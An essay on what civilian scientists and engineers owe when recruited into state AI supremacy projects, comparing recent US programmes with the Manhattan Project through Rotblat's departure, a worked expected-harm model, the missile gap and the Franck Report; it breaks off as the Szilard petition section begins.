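# What scientists and engineers owe when recruited into national projects for AI supremacy

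## Who is recruited and what they can do

A national AI supremacy project is an effort that a state directs, funds or contracts for in order to gain a lasting lead over rival states in advanced artificial intelligence. It depends on people with rare skills, most of them civilians. Some work in government laboratories or universities, and many work for frontier laboratories, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. A recruited researcher is any civilian scientist or engineer whose work contributes to the project, whoever pays their salary.

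What these people owe is a question of professional ethics and, in places, of law. It includes whether they may join at all, when they must object, refuse, leave or disclose what they know, and how much such a duty can require them to sacrifice. Physicists faced the question in the Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb programme of the Second World War, which American officials now cite by name when they call researchers to work on AI.

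### How the United States recruits

In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, toured several of his department's national laboratories. He said the country was "again calling on the brilliant minds of our great nation" (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Emphasizes Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization*, 2025). At Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, he told reporters that coming second in AI would be "equally harrowing" (Los Alamos Daily Post, *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*).

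On 28 February he repeated the comparison at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes the event, a day-long session that OpenAI and nine national laboratories hosted for more than 1,000 scientists. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that Anthropic also took part. The scientists tried the companies' models on research problems and judged the answers, which helped to improve later systems. A chemist who took part contributed a little to both a commercial product and a declared national race, and may well have thought of the day as a software trial.

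The formal programme followed on 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order founding the Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department runs. In the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described a "race for global technology dominance" and asked for an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The plan is to join the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, where researchers will train scientific models and build AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. Trump called on laboratory scientists, companies, universities, production plants and national security sites to take part. Agencies are to set up fellowships, internships and apprenticeships with places at the laboratories, and the Energy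 Department must vet outside collaborators and hold them to classification and export-control rules.

Most participants enter by applying. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told laboratory and industry executives that the department had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, in fields from energy and biology to space and national security. Teams usually keep ownership of what they invent, while the government gains the right to use it, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, according to Gil's interview in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The contributors include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours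 $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The mission's scale remains unsettled, since a year after the order Congress had not passed its 2027 funding and both chambers had turned down a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office.

The Genesis Mission's stated purpose fits the definition of a supremacy project, but its content fits less well. Much of the portfolio applies AI to other sciences, and a better fusion model does not by itself put a state ahead in AI. A researcher weighing an offer therefore has to look at the particular project as well as the mission's stated purpose.

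Military contracts draw people in differently, through their employers. Once a company signs, an engineer who helped to train its model becomes a contributor to military work without applying or changing jobs. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the War Department, announced agreements to run commercial AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, with Oracle joining hours later. A deal with Anthropic had already fallen through, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). In its release the War Department gave the purpose as "lawful operational use". The phrase resembles an "all lawful uses" clause, which lets the military use an AI model for anything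 the law permits, without further limits set by the developer.

The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Five days earlier Trump had ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reported, so the name refers to AI in general and not to machines that surpass people. The force does not build AI, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* makes clear that it will not work as a research laboratory. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology, and Clayton has put the reporting of AI incidents near the top of its agenda, according to MeriTalk (2026). It is also meant to keep the United States ahead. "The risk of not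 being first is high," Clayton told the Wall Street Journal, as Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported, and he argued that being first would leave the country better able to deal with the dangers, above all those from its adversaries.

### China

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then assigned fields to leading companies: self-driving cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. Under a policy of military-civil fusion, the Communist Party also expects civilian firms and universities to share useful technology with the armed forces. In August 2025 the State Council added the "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through industry and public services.

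The Chinese state directs this work, though more loosely than it would a single project with one chief and one site. Private companies do much of the work with their own money and for their own markets. The Chinese case matters to the ethics of joining mostly because it mirrors the American one. Clayton's argument about adversaries applies equally well in Beijing with the names exchanged, and each programme is the best argument for recruiting to the other. If the argument is enough to justify taking part, it justifies researchers on both sides, and it is then hard to see how it could ever give anyone a reason to stop. A Chinese researcher with doubts also has fewer courts, newspapers and rival employers to turn to.

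### The comparison with 1942–45

The wartime programme ran on a short calendar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a uranium bomb |
| August 1942 | The US Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District to build the weapon |
| Spring 1943 | The Los Alamos laboratory begins work under J. Robert Oppenheimer |
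| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test in New Mexico, the first nuclear explosion |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima, and three days later another on Nagasaki |

Many Manhattan Project scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. This gave them a conditional justification, one that held only while Germany might build a bomb. Germany's surrender in May 1945, ninety days before Hiroshima, plainly ended that threat. The present AI race has no comparable end date, because a country that is ahead must keep working to stay ahead. A researcher who joins because China is close behind would therefore do well to write down beforehand what evidence would change her mind.

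The larger difference is that the bomb had one customer and one use, while a frontier laboratory trains a general model and sells it to students, hospitals, banks and armed forces. Working for an employer outside government is not new, since the University of California ran Los Alamos under contract. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber opened a course of lectures for new arrivals at Los Alamos by telling them that the object was a practical military weapon. Tens of thousands of workers in the uranium and plutonium plants didn't learn this until Hiroshima, but the scientists at the lecture knew what they had joined. Many researchers at frontier laboratories never chose weapons work, and some took their jobs before the company had any military customers. Whether they choose it by staying after the company signs a military contract is one of the harder questions in this subject.

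Scholars of nuclear policy also object to the comparison. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, grants that it is apt in one respect, since a president who can order a nuclear launch and a chief executive who can order a model's release both hold enormous power alone. But she argues that a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas the harm from AI comes later, when people use a released model maliciously at scale. She also cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

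The history of the Manhattan Project raises further doubts about a national project for AI supremacy. A trained model is a file that a thief can copy, whereas a bomb needs fissile material, which takes large plants to produce and which inspectors can count. The Manhattan Project was finished when the weapon worked, but "dominance" has no such end point. The project also did not win a lasting lead, because the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

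These objections are strong reasons not to copy the Manhattan Project as policy, but weaker reasons not to study the people who worked on it. Officials chose the comparison to recruit people, so the people they approach can fairly ask what the earlier recruits came to think of their own role.

### The choices open to a researcher

A researcher who has received an offer, or who discovers that her existing work now feeds a supremacy project, has more than two options. In order of rising conflict with the project, she can:

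1. Join, or carry on, with or without conditions. Turning down an offer belongs at this end too, and it is usually the cheapest form of refusal, because the project has no hold on her yet.
2. Stay and argue inside, through memoranda, meetings and petitions to those in charge.
3. Refuse one task. This is conscientious refusal, which means declining to do assigned work because one believes it wrong. It differs from shirking in that the refuser gives her reason openly.
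4. Leave quietly. The project loses her labour and learns little from the loss.
5. Leave publicly and give reasons, without revealing secrets.
6. Disclose to an authority, such as a regulator, an inspector or a legislature. Here whistleblowing begins: disclosing an organisation's wrongdoing or danger, without its permission, to people who could act on it.
7. Disclose to the public, usually through the press. Where the material is classified this is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive.
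8. Pass the work to a rival, so that no single state holds the lead.

People who have made the last choice have sometimes appealed to internationalist loyalty, the view that a scientist's first allegiance is to humanity or to science across borders rather than to one state. Many who hold that view conclude only that scientists should publish openly and keep talking to foreign colleagues. The last choice carries severe legal danger. In November 2026 the US Justice Department announced a task force whose aims include protecting American AI against misuse by foreign states, according to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

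The options are ordered by how much they conflict with the project, which doesn't exactly match their moral worth or how much a person loses by choosing them. Someone who makes a protected report to an inspector may lose less than someone who resigns and forfeits years of pay in shares. Staying to argue can be the most useful thing a senior scientist does, but it can also be an excuse to stay for a whole career.

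### Judging the choices

The case against taking part usually starts from complicity, which is blame for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. Philosophers disagree about how much a person must contribute or know to be complicit. General-purpose research is hard to judge by any of their standards, because the same work may improve both a medical assistant and a targeting system.

Hundreds of people may work on a single model, and when each contributes only a little to an outcome, it is harder to hold any of them responsible for it. This is known as the problem of many hands. MeriTalk reported that in October 2026 Clayton told developers, speaking of AI agents that break into websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". That settles which organisation answers to the government, but not what blame, if any, falls on the engineer who built one component or the colleague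 who kept her doubts about it to herself.

Recruits are replaceable to the degree that someone else would do the same work if they refused. In the United States, the Genesis Mission drew roughly seventeen proposals for every project it started, so another team could probably replace one that withdrew on principle. The War Department says it is building its systems to avoid dependence on any one supplier, which weakens the leverage of a company that refuses, and of its staff. But few people can design a training run for a frontier model, and a replacement may take longer to find or be less careful. Even perfect replaceability shows only that refusing would not change the outcome. A person can have reason not to do a wrong herself even when she can't prevent it, though the strength of that reason depends on one's theory of complicity.

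Finally, people who refuse or disclose can lose a promotion, a security clearance or a work visa, and in the extreme case go to prison for years. Demandingness is the question of how much personal sacrifice a moral duty can require before it stops being a duty. Past that point an act is supererogatory, meaning good to do but not required. One can admire the engineer who goes to prison for a disclosure without thinking that every colleague who kept silent did wrong. Silence is much harder to excuse in someone who could have raised the same danger in a meeting and risked only brief embarrassment.

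## Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos, 1944

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked at Los Alamos for less than a year and left in December 1944, more than four months before Germany surrendered. Historians know of no other scientist who left the laboratory on moral grounds during the war. He had joined only because he feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first, and by his own account he asked to leave soon after hearing that Germany was not building one. He gave that account publicly only four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), a memoir for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

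### Why he joined

In early 1939, in Warsaw, Rotblat's experiments showed that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons could split further nuclei, and he calculated that the chain reaction might be fast enough to cause a huge explosion. He felt that scientists should not work on weapons and tried to forget the idea. But much of the research leading to fission had come from Germany, and he worried that German physicists might not share his scruples, as he recalled in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*.

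That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. In August he went back to fetch his wife, Tola, but she was too ill to travel. He asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein found no fault in the calculations. He said the decision was up to Rotblat's own conscience, but that he himself would not work on one. Rotblat described the conversation in a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History published as *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*.

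War broke out days after Rotblat returned to Liverpool. Germany overran Poland within weeks, and in November he proposed to Chadwick that they start work on a bomb. By then he had eased his conscience by reasoning that if Hitler had the bomb, only the threat of retaliation in kind could stop him from using it. Rotblat intended that nobody would ever drop the bomb, even on Germany. The Liverpool experiments helped to show that a bomb was feasible, and the British report that drew on them helped to persuade the Americans to go ahead. Rotblat told Sherwin that he felt more responsible than people whom others had recruited, because he had started this work himself.

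Lise Meitner, who had worked out the physics of fission with her nephew Otto Frisch, refused any part in the wartime bomb project, and so did Max Born, according to Marnham in *Shadow of the Bomb*. Meitner's refusal did not depend on Germany's progress, so she did not need intelligence reports. But if Germany had been close to a bomb and every Allied physicist had refused as she did, Hitler would have had the only one. Rotblat's position avoided that risk but made him depend on information that other people controlled.

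### What he learned at Los Alamos

Rotblat arrived early in 1944. The rules required British citizenship, which he didn't have, but General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, had agreed to admit him at Chadwick's request. His job was to measure the gamma rays that accompany fission. The size of the project struck him most. The United States had almost unlimited resources, untouched by bombing, and was still far from a weapon, so he thought it very unlikely that Germany could build one while losing a war. He stayed, unhappily, because he couldn't rule out a German shortcut.

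In March Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was living, and remarked that the bomb was meant to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was appalled, since thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany. His accounts of the remark differ. In his memoir, subduing the Soviets is the "real purpose" of the bomb, but he described it to Sherwin as one purpose among others. The Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* quotes a version in which it is the "whole purpose". The difference matters because a bomb built to deter Germany could also have served against the Soviet Union later. Groves's testimony supports the substance of the story. In 1954 he said under oath that within about two weeks of taking charge of the project he had come to see Russia as the enemy, and that he ran the project on that basis.

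The remark exposed a weakness in Rotblat's position. He had set his own condition for taking part, and Groves had never agreed to it. Someone who helps to build a weapon for one purpose can't control what its owners will use it for, so she has to weigh the harm from their likely uses when deciding whether to take part. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, talked to him about one such harm, a nuclear arms race between East and West. Rotblat told Sherwin that he had never thought in those terms before.

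Even so, he worked on for another eight months. Chadwick, who had moved to Washington to head the British scientists there, saw intelligence that others did not. On a visit to Los Alamos, he told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb, which finally convinced Rotblat to leave.

The Germans had in fact given up any serious attempt in 1942. Alsos, an American intelligence operation, followed the Allied armies into Europe to learn how far German physicists had got. Late in 1944 its members entered Strasbourg and found direct evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, wrote in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012) that Groves was convinced at the end of November or the beginning of December. Groves then tried to limit the spread of the news to keep the scientists working, though Samuel Goudsmit, the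 scientific head of Alsos, probably told some of them when he got back. Sherwin's understanding was that Los Alamos as a whole heard much later.

Rotblat insisted to Sherwin that Chadwick had told him in October, before the Strasbourg find, and suggested that intelligence officers already had some earlier information. The Energy Department dates the conversation to November. Rotblat also told Sherwin that he had reached Los Alamos in January 1944, but Groves's appointment book shows him in Washington on 25 February, on his way there. Since he misdated his arrival by a month or more, he could have misdated Chadwick's visit too. On either date, he knew months before most of his colleagues.

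### The terms on which he left

Chadwick was unhappy about Rotblat's request to leave and expected trouble with the Americans. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos then showed Chadwick a thick dossier of allegations that Rotblat was a spy. According to the dossier, Rotblat had arranged through a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. In fact, he had been visiting a young woman in Santa Fe to help her through some private distress. Chadwick had given him permission, but the visits broke a security rule. The agents' reports gave dates and places, so Rotblat could show that he had been elsewhere, and the intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless.

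He still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, Rotblat said in an e-mail exchange shortly before his death that security officials had threatened to arrest him if he told anyone. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story that was partly true, that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He had heard nothing of her for a long time. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944 and learned in 1945 that she had not survived.

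Rotblat's silence mattered more to the project than the loss of one physicist. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason he had, and he knew that the reason no longer held. Telling them was the most useful thing he could have done, and also the most likely to put him in prison. It's hard to say that he owed them that much in wartime, as a foreigner already suspected of spying. His silence after the war is harder to explain by fear alone. He told Sherwin that he hadn't wanted to talk about it, and that he wrote the memoir only when an editor of the *Bulletin* pressed him.

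Rotblat's memoir draws on conversations before and after his departure to give three reasons why scientists who had feared a German bomb did not leave with him. The most common was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and meant to discuss the bomb's use after the test. Others believed the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan, and put off their worries until the war was over. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat added that these three groups were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

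Curiosity explains why someone stays, but it doesn't justify building a weapon. Fear for a career raises the question of how much sacrifice a duty can require, and Rotblat's case is a poor guide to how much leaving would have harmed others. The spying charge kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. But he had a post waiting in Liverpool, under a professor who wanted him back, and an American colleague of the same age may have had nothing comparable.

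### What his archive and his biographer add

Rotblat opened the memoir with a warning that he had left out "extraneous personal elements", though these were not unimportant. Later research has recovered some of them. Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, reported that papers in the archive contradict parts of the account. Rotblat wrote that he had packed all his documents from Los Alamos into a box, which vanished on the train between Washington and New York, yet the archive holds papers from Los Alamos. The catalogue, Cambridge University Library's *Nuclear physics and medical physics research, 1937*, describes them as "a small group". Rotblat might have sent some papers separately and forgotten it after forty years, or the story of the box might have become exaggerated as he retold it.

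Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, raises a more serious doubt. According to Wellerstein, who heard him speak, Brown argues that Rotblat was pushed out. Several French scientists attached to the project wanted to return to liberated Paris, where their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a known Communist. Groves objected, and in the quarrel that followed it suited Chadwick to remove all the non-British members of the British team. Brown (2025) writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that Chadwick also saw "very obvious advantages" in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where nobody could match his experience with the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Brown judges the departure "far more complicated" than the memoir's account but "no less noble".

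These motives are compatible. Chadwick's wish to move Rotblat explains why Chadwick let him go, but does not show that Rotblat would otherwise have stayed. The French quarrel surfaced in December, after the date Rotblat gave for his request, though he is the only source for that date. Documents from the time are unlikely to settle the matter, because the cover story would have put a personal reason on file whether or not his real reason was moral.

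Brown's research shows that Rotblat did not end all involvement with weapons work when he left Los Alamos. For several years after the war he taught nuclear physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme, and Chadwick wanted him to collate the data British scientists had brought home from the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics around 1950.

So Rotblat certainly left before Germany's defeat, under a cover story, while nearly everyone else stayed. The evidence that he left for reasons of conscience is mainly his own account, which he gave much later. Readers can judge the argument he made from those reasons separately, since its merit doesn't depend on who made it.

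### The argument and its threshold

Rotblat's conditional justification runs as follows:

1. Helping to build a weapon of mass destruction is wrong unless it prevents a greater harm.
2. A bomb in Hitler's hands alone would be a greater harm.
3. There is a real chance that Germany will build one.
4. An Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his.
5. It is therefore permissible to help build the Allied bomb, for as long as points 3 and 4 are true.

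After Chadwick's news, point 3 no longer held. According to Underwood's biography *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), Rotblat also gave up point 4 after the war, when he came to think that Hitler would have used the bomb whatever the consequences. If so, the argument had failed from the beginning. An Allied bomb might still have helped to defeat a nuclear-armed Germany, but Rotblat had ruled out using it.

How large the chance in point 3 must be depends on the harms involved and how much taking part reduces the risk. In an invented example, a rival monopoly on the weapon would do 100 units of harm, taking part cuts the risk of that monopoly by 40%, and taking part itself does 10 units of harm. If the rival's chance of success is *p*, taking part prevents 0.4 × 100 × *p*, or 40*p*, units of expected harm (the size of a harm multiplied by its probability). This exceeds the 10 units of harm it does only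 if *p* is above 25%. Taking part is therefore justified at a 50% chance, when it prevents 20 units, but not at 5%, when it prevents 2.

A single physicist contributes only a small part of both the benefit and the harm. As long as both shrink in proportion, the threshold stays at 25%, so her small share is not a reason for or against taking part.

The threshold is much more sensitive to the stakes. If the rival monopoly would do 1,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 2.5%, so a 5% chance is enough to justify taking part. This may explain why Rotblat kept working for most of 1944 while thinking a German bomb very unlikely. It is also the argument's weak point, because someone who sets the stakes high enough can call her justification conditional but will never see evidence that ends it.

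So far the rival's chance of success has been treated as fixed, but a project can raise it by frightening the rival into working harder or by showing it what is possible. Suppose one's own effort adds *s* to that chance. Taking part still removes 40% of the risk, but 60% of the added risk remains, so the harm of taking part rises from 10 to 10 + 60*s*.

| Added to the rival's chance | Harm of taking part | Taking part is justified if the rival's original chance exceeds |
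|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 25% |
| 10 percentage points | 16 | 40% |
| 20 percentage points | 22 | 55% |

A recruit who thinks the rival has a 50% chance of success should therefore still join if the project would raise that chance by 10 percentage points, but stay out if it would raise it by 20. In the 1940s the American bomb spurred the Soviet Union, as Bohr had feared, and Rotblat had not considered the Soviets when he joined.

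Meitner would presumably have rejected the whole calculation. Someone who thinks building such a weapon is wrong no matter what it prevents would deny point 1, and no value of *p* would change their mind.

### Honest mistakes and the duty to check

The fear of a German bomb was groundless from 1942 on, before Los Alamos opened. "But we did not know this at the time," Rotblat wrote in Times Higher Education's *Menacing monster with 70,000 heads*. A person who acts on a reasonable but false belief may do harm without deserving blame. The belief was reasonable in 1939, because German chemists had discovered fission and a German scientific journal had mentioned its possible military use. Rotblat, who was not an absolute pacifist, wrote that he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

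That excuse applies to joining, but it applies to staying only while the belief remains reasonable. People who rely on a belief to justify working on a weapon should check it more carefully than they would most beliefs. How much checking they owe depends on the stakes and on what they can find out. Most scientists at Los Alamos had no access to intelligence on Germany, and asking for it would have drawn security officers' attention. But they could have reasoned from the size of the American effort, as Rotblat did, or asked Groves or Oppenheimer, before the question became urgent, to tell them if the German threat ended.

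Those who do have the information owe more. Groves knew that the danger motivating some of his recruits had passed, and he tried to keep this from them so that they would go on working. He bears much of the blame for their mistake in the winter of 1944–45. After Germany surrendered, ignorance no longer excused anyone.

The invented numbers also illustrate the value of checking. Suppose a recruit puts the rival's chance of success at 50% because she can't tell which of two situations she is in, and she thinks them equally likely. Either the rival is racing in earnest and has a 95% chance, or it has all but given up and has a 5% chance. If she joins without checking, she can expect a net gain of 10 units. If she checks first and joins only if the rival is racing, she gains 28 units in one situation and nothing in the other, an average of 14. The information is therefore worth 4 units, two-fifths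 of the harm of taking part, provided that getting it doesn't cause a harmful delay.

Someone who joined only because of the rival must stop once she learns the truth about it. She may have a new reason to continue, but she has to test it as strictly as the old one and with more suspicion, because by then her colleagues, her half-finished experiment and her salary all incline her to stay.

### The missile gap

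American strategists made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, many officials feared a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would have enough of a lead in intercontinental missiles to launch a surprise attack on American bombers. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force. He believed in the gap and saw his work on nuclear war planning as a way to prevent such an attack.

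In his 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg recalled that General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, estimated in August 1961 that the Soviet Union had about 1,000 intercontinental missiles. According to Ellsberg, satellite photographs soon showed that it had four. The official American estimate that September was more cautious, at 10 to 25 launchers, but it also showed no Soviet lead, since the United States already had several dozen. Ellsberg kept working on defence for years afterwards, and came to see his part in the nuclear build-up as the greatest mistake of his life.

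Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, compares the Manhattan Project with the US missile race against the Soviet Union. Germany had decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided against a rapid missile build-up in 1958, so in both cases the Americans were racing a rival that had dropped out. He thinks the early participants were arguably right, given what they knew. He advises AI researchers to make sure they really are in a race, to be careful when officials emphasise secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

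The checks came late, and they came from soldiers and satellites rather than from the scientists whose work depended on the estimates. Such estimates can also be expected to run high, because the people who make them may gain from a larger threat. The Air Force, which stood to gain bombers and missiles from a large Soviet threat, produced some of the highest figures. In *Why policymakers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, Belfield and a colleague use the political scientist Charles Glaser's term "suboptimal arming" for a build-up that poorly fits the danger a state faces, which they attribute partly to cognitive and cultural biases. A recruit can't check an estimate herself, but she can ask who made it and what they would lose if it were lower. The same questions apply to a claim that China is close behind in AI.

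### The case for those who stayed

The war with Japan gave Rotblat's colleagues their best reason to stay. In early 1945, battle, bombing and famine were killing huge numbers of people across Asia, many of them civilians under Japanese occupation. A weapon that ended the war even a few months sooner could save more lives than it took, and this reason didn't depend on Germany. Rotblat recalled in the National Security Archive interview that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners changed many minds, and he attributed this to the psychology of war. That may explain how his colleagues reached their view, but it doesn't show that they were wrong.

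But it was a justification for a different act. They had joined to make sure that nobody would use the bomb, and now they were to build one for use on cities. The harm of taking part, which the example set at a modest 10, now included the near-certain deaths of tens of thousands of civilians. That could still be the lesser harm if no other way of ending the war would have killed fewer people. The scientists who stayed for this reason needed to ask whether there was such a way, and those who put off all discussion until peace had chosen not to.

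The other defence of staying is that only people inside could shape what came after. Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb, as far as anyone knows, and because he kept silent, it changed no colleague's mind. Many who stayed came out of the war with an authority that no outsider had, and used it to campaign for international control of nuclear energy. But Rotblat had influence after the war too, and he later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. He did give up any say in how the United States used the bomb in 1945. To have that say, his colleagues had to speak before the weapon was ready, and those who waited for the test to succeed had only three weeks before Hiroshima.

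## The Franck Report and the Szilard petition, 1945

Scientists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory made the most organised attempt from inside the Manhattan Project to influence the bomb's use. The laboratory's name was a cover for work on reactors and plutonium. Most of that work was finished by the spring of 1945, so its scientists had time to think about what would follow, while their colleagues at Los Alamos were hurrying to complete the weapon.

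On 1 June the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up to advise him on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Arthur Compton, the Chicago laboratory's director, brought the news back, and the physicist James Franck then formed a committee to study the question. Its other members were Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939. Rabinowitch wrote most of the text, which the committee finished on 11 June.

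### The argument of the Franck Report

*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) begins by explaining why scientists were writing about politics. For five years they had been among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", and they thought this knowledge obliged them to speak, though they claimed no authority on national policy. The committee thought scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, as earlier scientists could, because nuclear weapons were so destructive.

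The Franck Report then argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years. Secrecy would fail because British scientists already knew most of the physics and Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the earth's land, almost certainly had some of its own. American industry could build more and bigger bombs than any other country's, but a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack and might tempt a frightened rival to strike first. The committee expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the report.

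That left two ways to protect the country. One was to scatter its cities and factories so widely that no area of 500 square miles was worth destroying. The other was an international agreement backed by inspection, under which a control board would either ration uranium ore or keep account of every pound mined. An agreement needed trust, and the committee feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy that trust, because other countries would not believe a nation that had secretly built such a weapon, suddenly used it and then proposed to ban it. Army censors later inked out a sentence that made the point more bluntly. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) deciphered it as expressing a fear that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany", though he was not certain of the word "nascent".

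The committee therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan kept fighting, the United States could use the bomb against it with the approval of the United Nations and the American public, perhaps after an ultimatum.

The Franck Report argued that an early attack would be an even worse idea if international control was hopeless. The first explosion would start the arms race, so the United States would do better to delay it while building a real stockpile, which the committee thought would take five or six years. The case against a surprise attack therefore held whether or not one was hopeful about control. The case for a demonstration depended on that hope, because a demonstration would also start the race, and the committee admitted that a pessimist might prefer to keep the bomb secret.

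This argument concerns American interests more than the people of Hiroshima. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, calls the committee's reasons tactical rather than ethical, and points out that officials and historians have often mistaken the report for outright opposition to using the bomb. He is right about the argument's structure, though the committee did describe the weapon as a method of "wholesale destruction of civilian life". The report's main gap is that the committee granted that early use might save American lives, and said the loss of trust might outweigh this, but did not try to compare the two.

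### The Scientific Panel's reply

Compton sent the report to Washington on 12 June with his own memorandum, in which he objected that delay would prolong the war and lead to more deaths. He also helped judge the dissenters' case as a member of the Scientific Panel that advised the Interim Committee. The panel's other three physicists were Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who signed for the group.

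The panel replied on 16 June. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) advised the government to tell Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before using it. They reported that scientists disagreed about a demonstration, but they could propose none "likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended by saying that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised.

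The panel's admission of limited competence should have weakened its rejection of a demonstration as much as it weakened Franck's proposal. Whether a demonstration would persuade Japan's leaders to surrender depended mostly on Japanese politics, and Oppenheimer knew no more about that than Franck did. The panel could still offer an opinion, since the government had asked for one and advisers can give an opinion while admitting its limits.

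The panel was, however, competent to judge the technical part of the question. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, wrote decades later that the scientists should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the details. Wellerstein (2012) observes in *Martian perspectives* that they put enormous effort into making the bomb deadlier but never tried to find out whether it could end the war without bloodshed. One reason the panel could honestly say it had no workable demonstration to propose is that nobody had tried to design one.

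On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's office for scientific information. Five days later an aide told Stimson about the Franck Report and wrongly described it as opposing any use of the bomb against any enemy at that time.

### Two drafts of a petition

Szilard had already tried to reach the president. Einstein gave him a letter of introduction to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died before Szilard could meet him. That spring Szilard took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who refused to share it with Truman (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb*, 2016). In July he turned to a petition.

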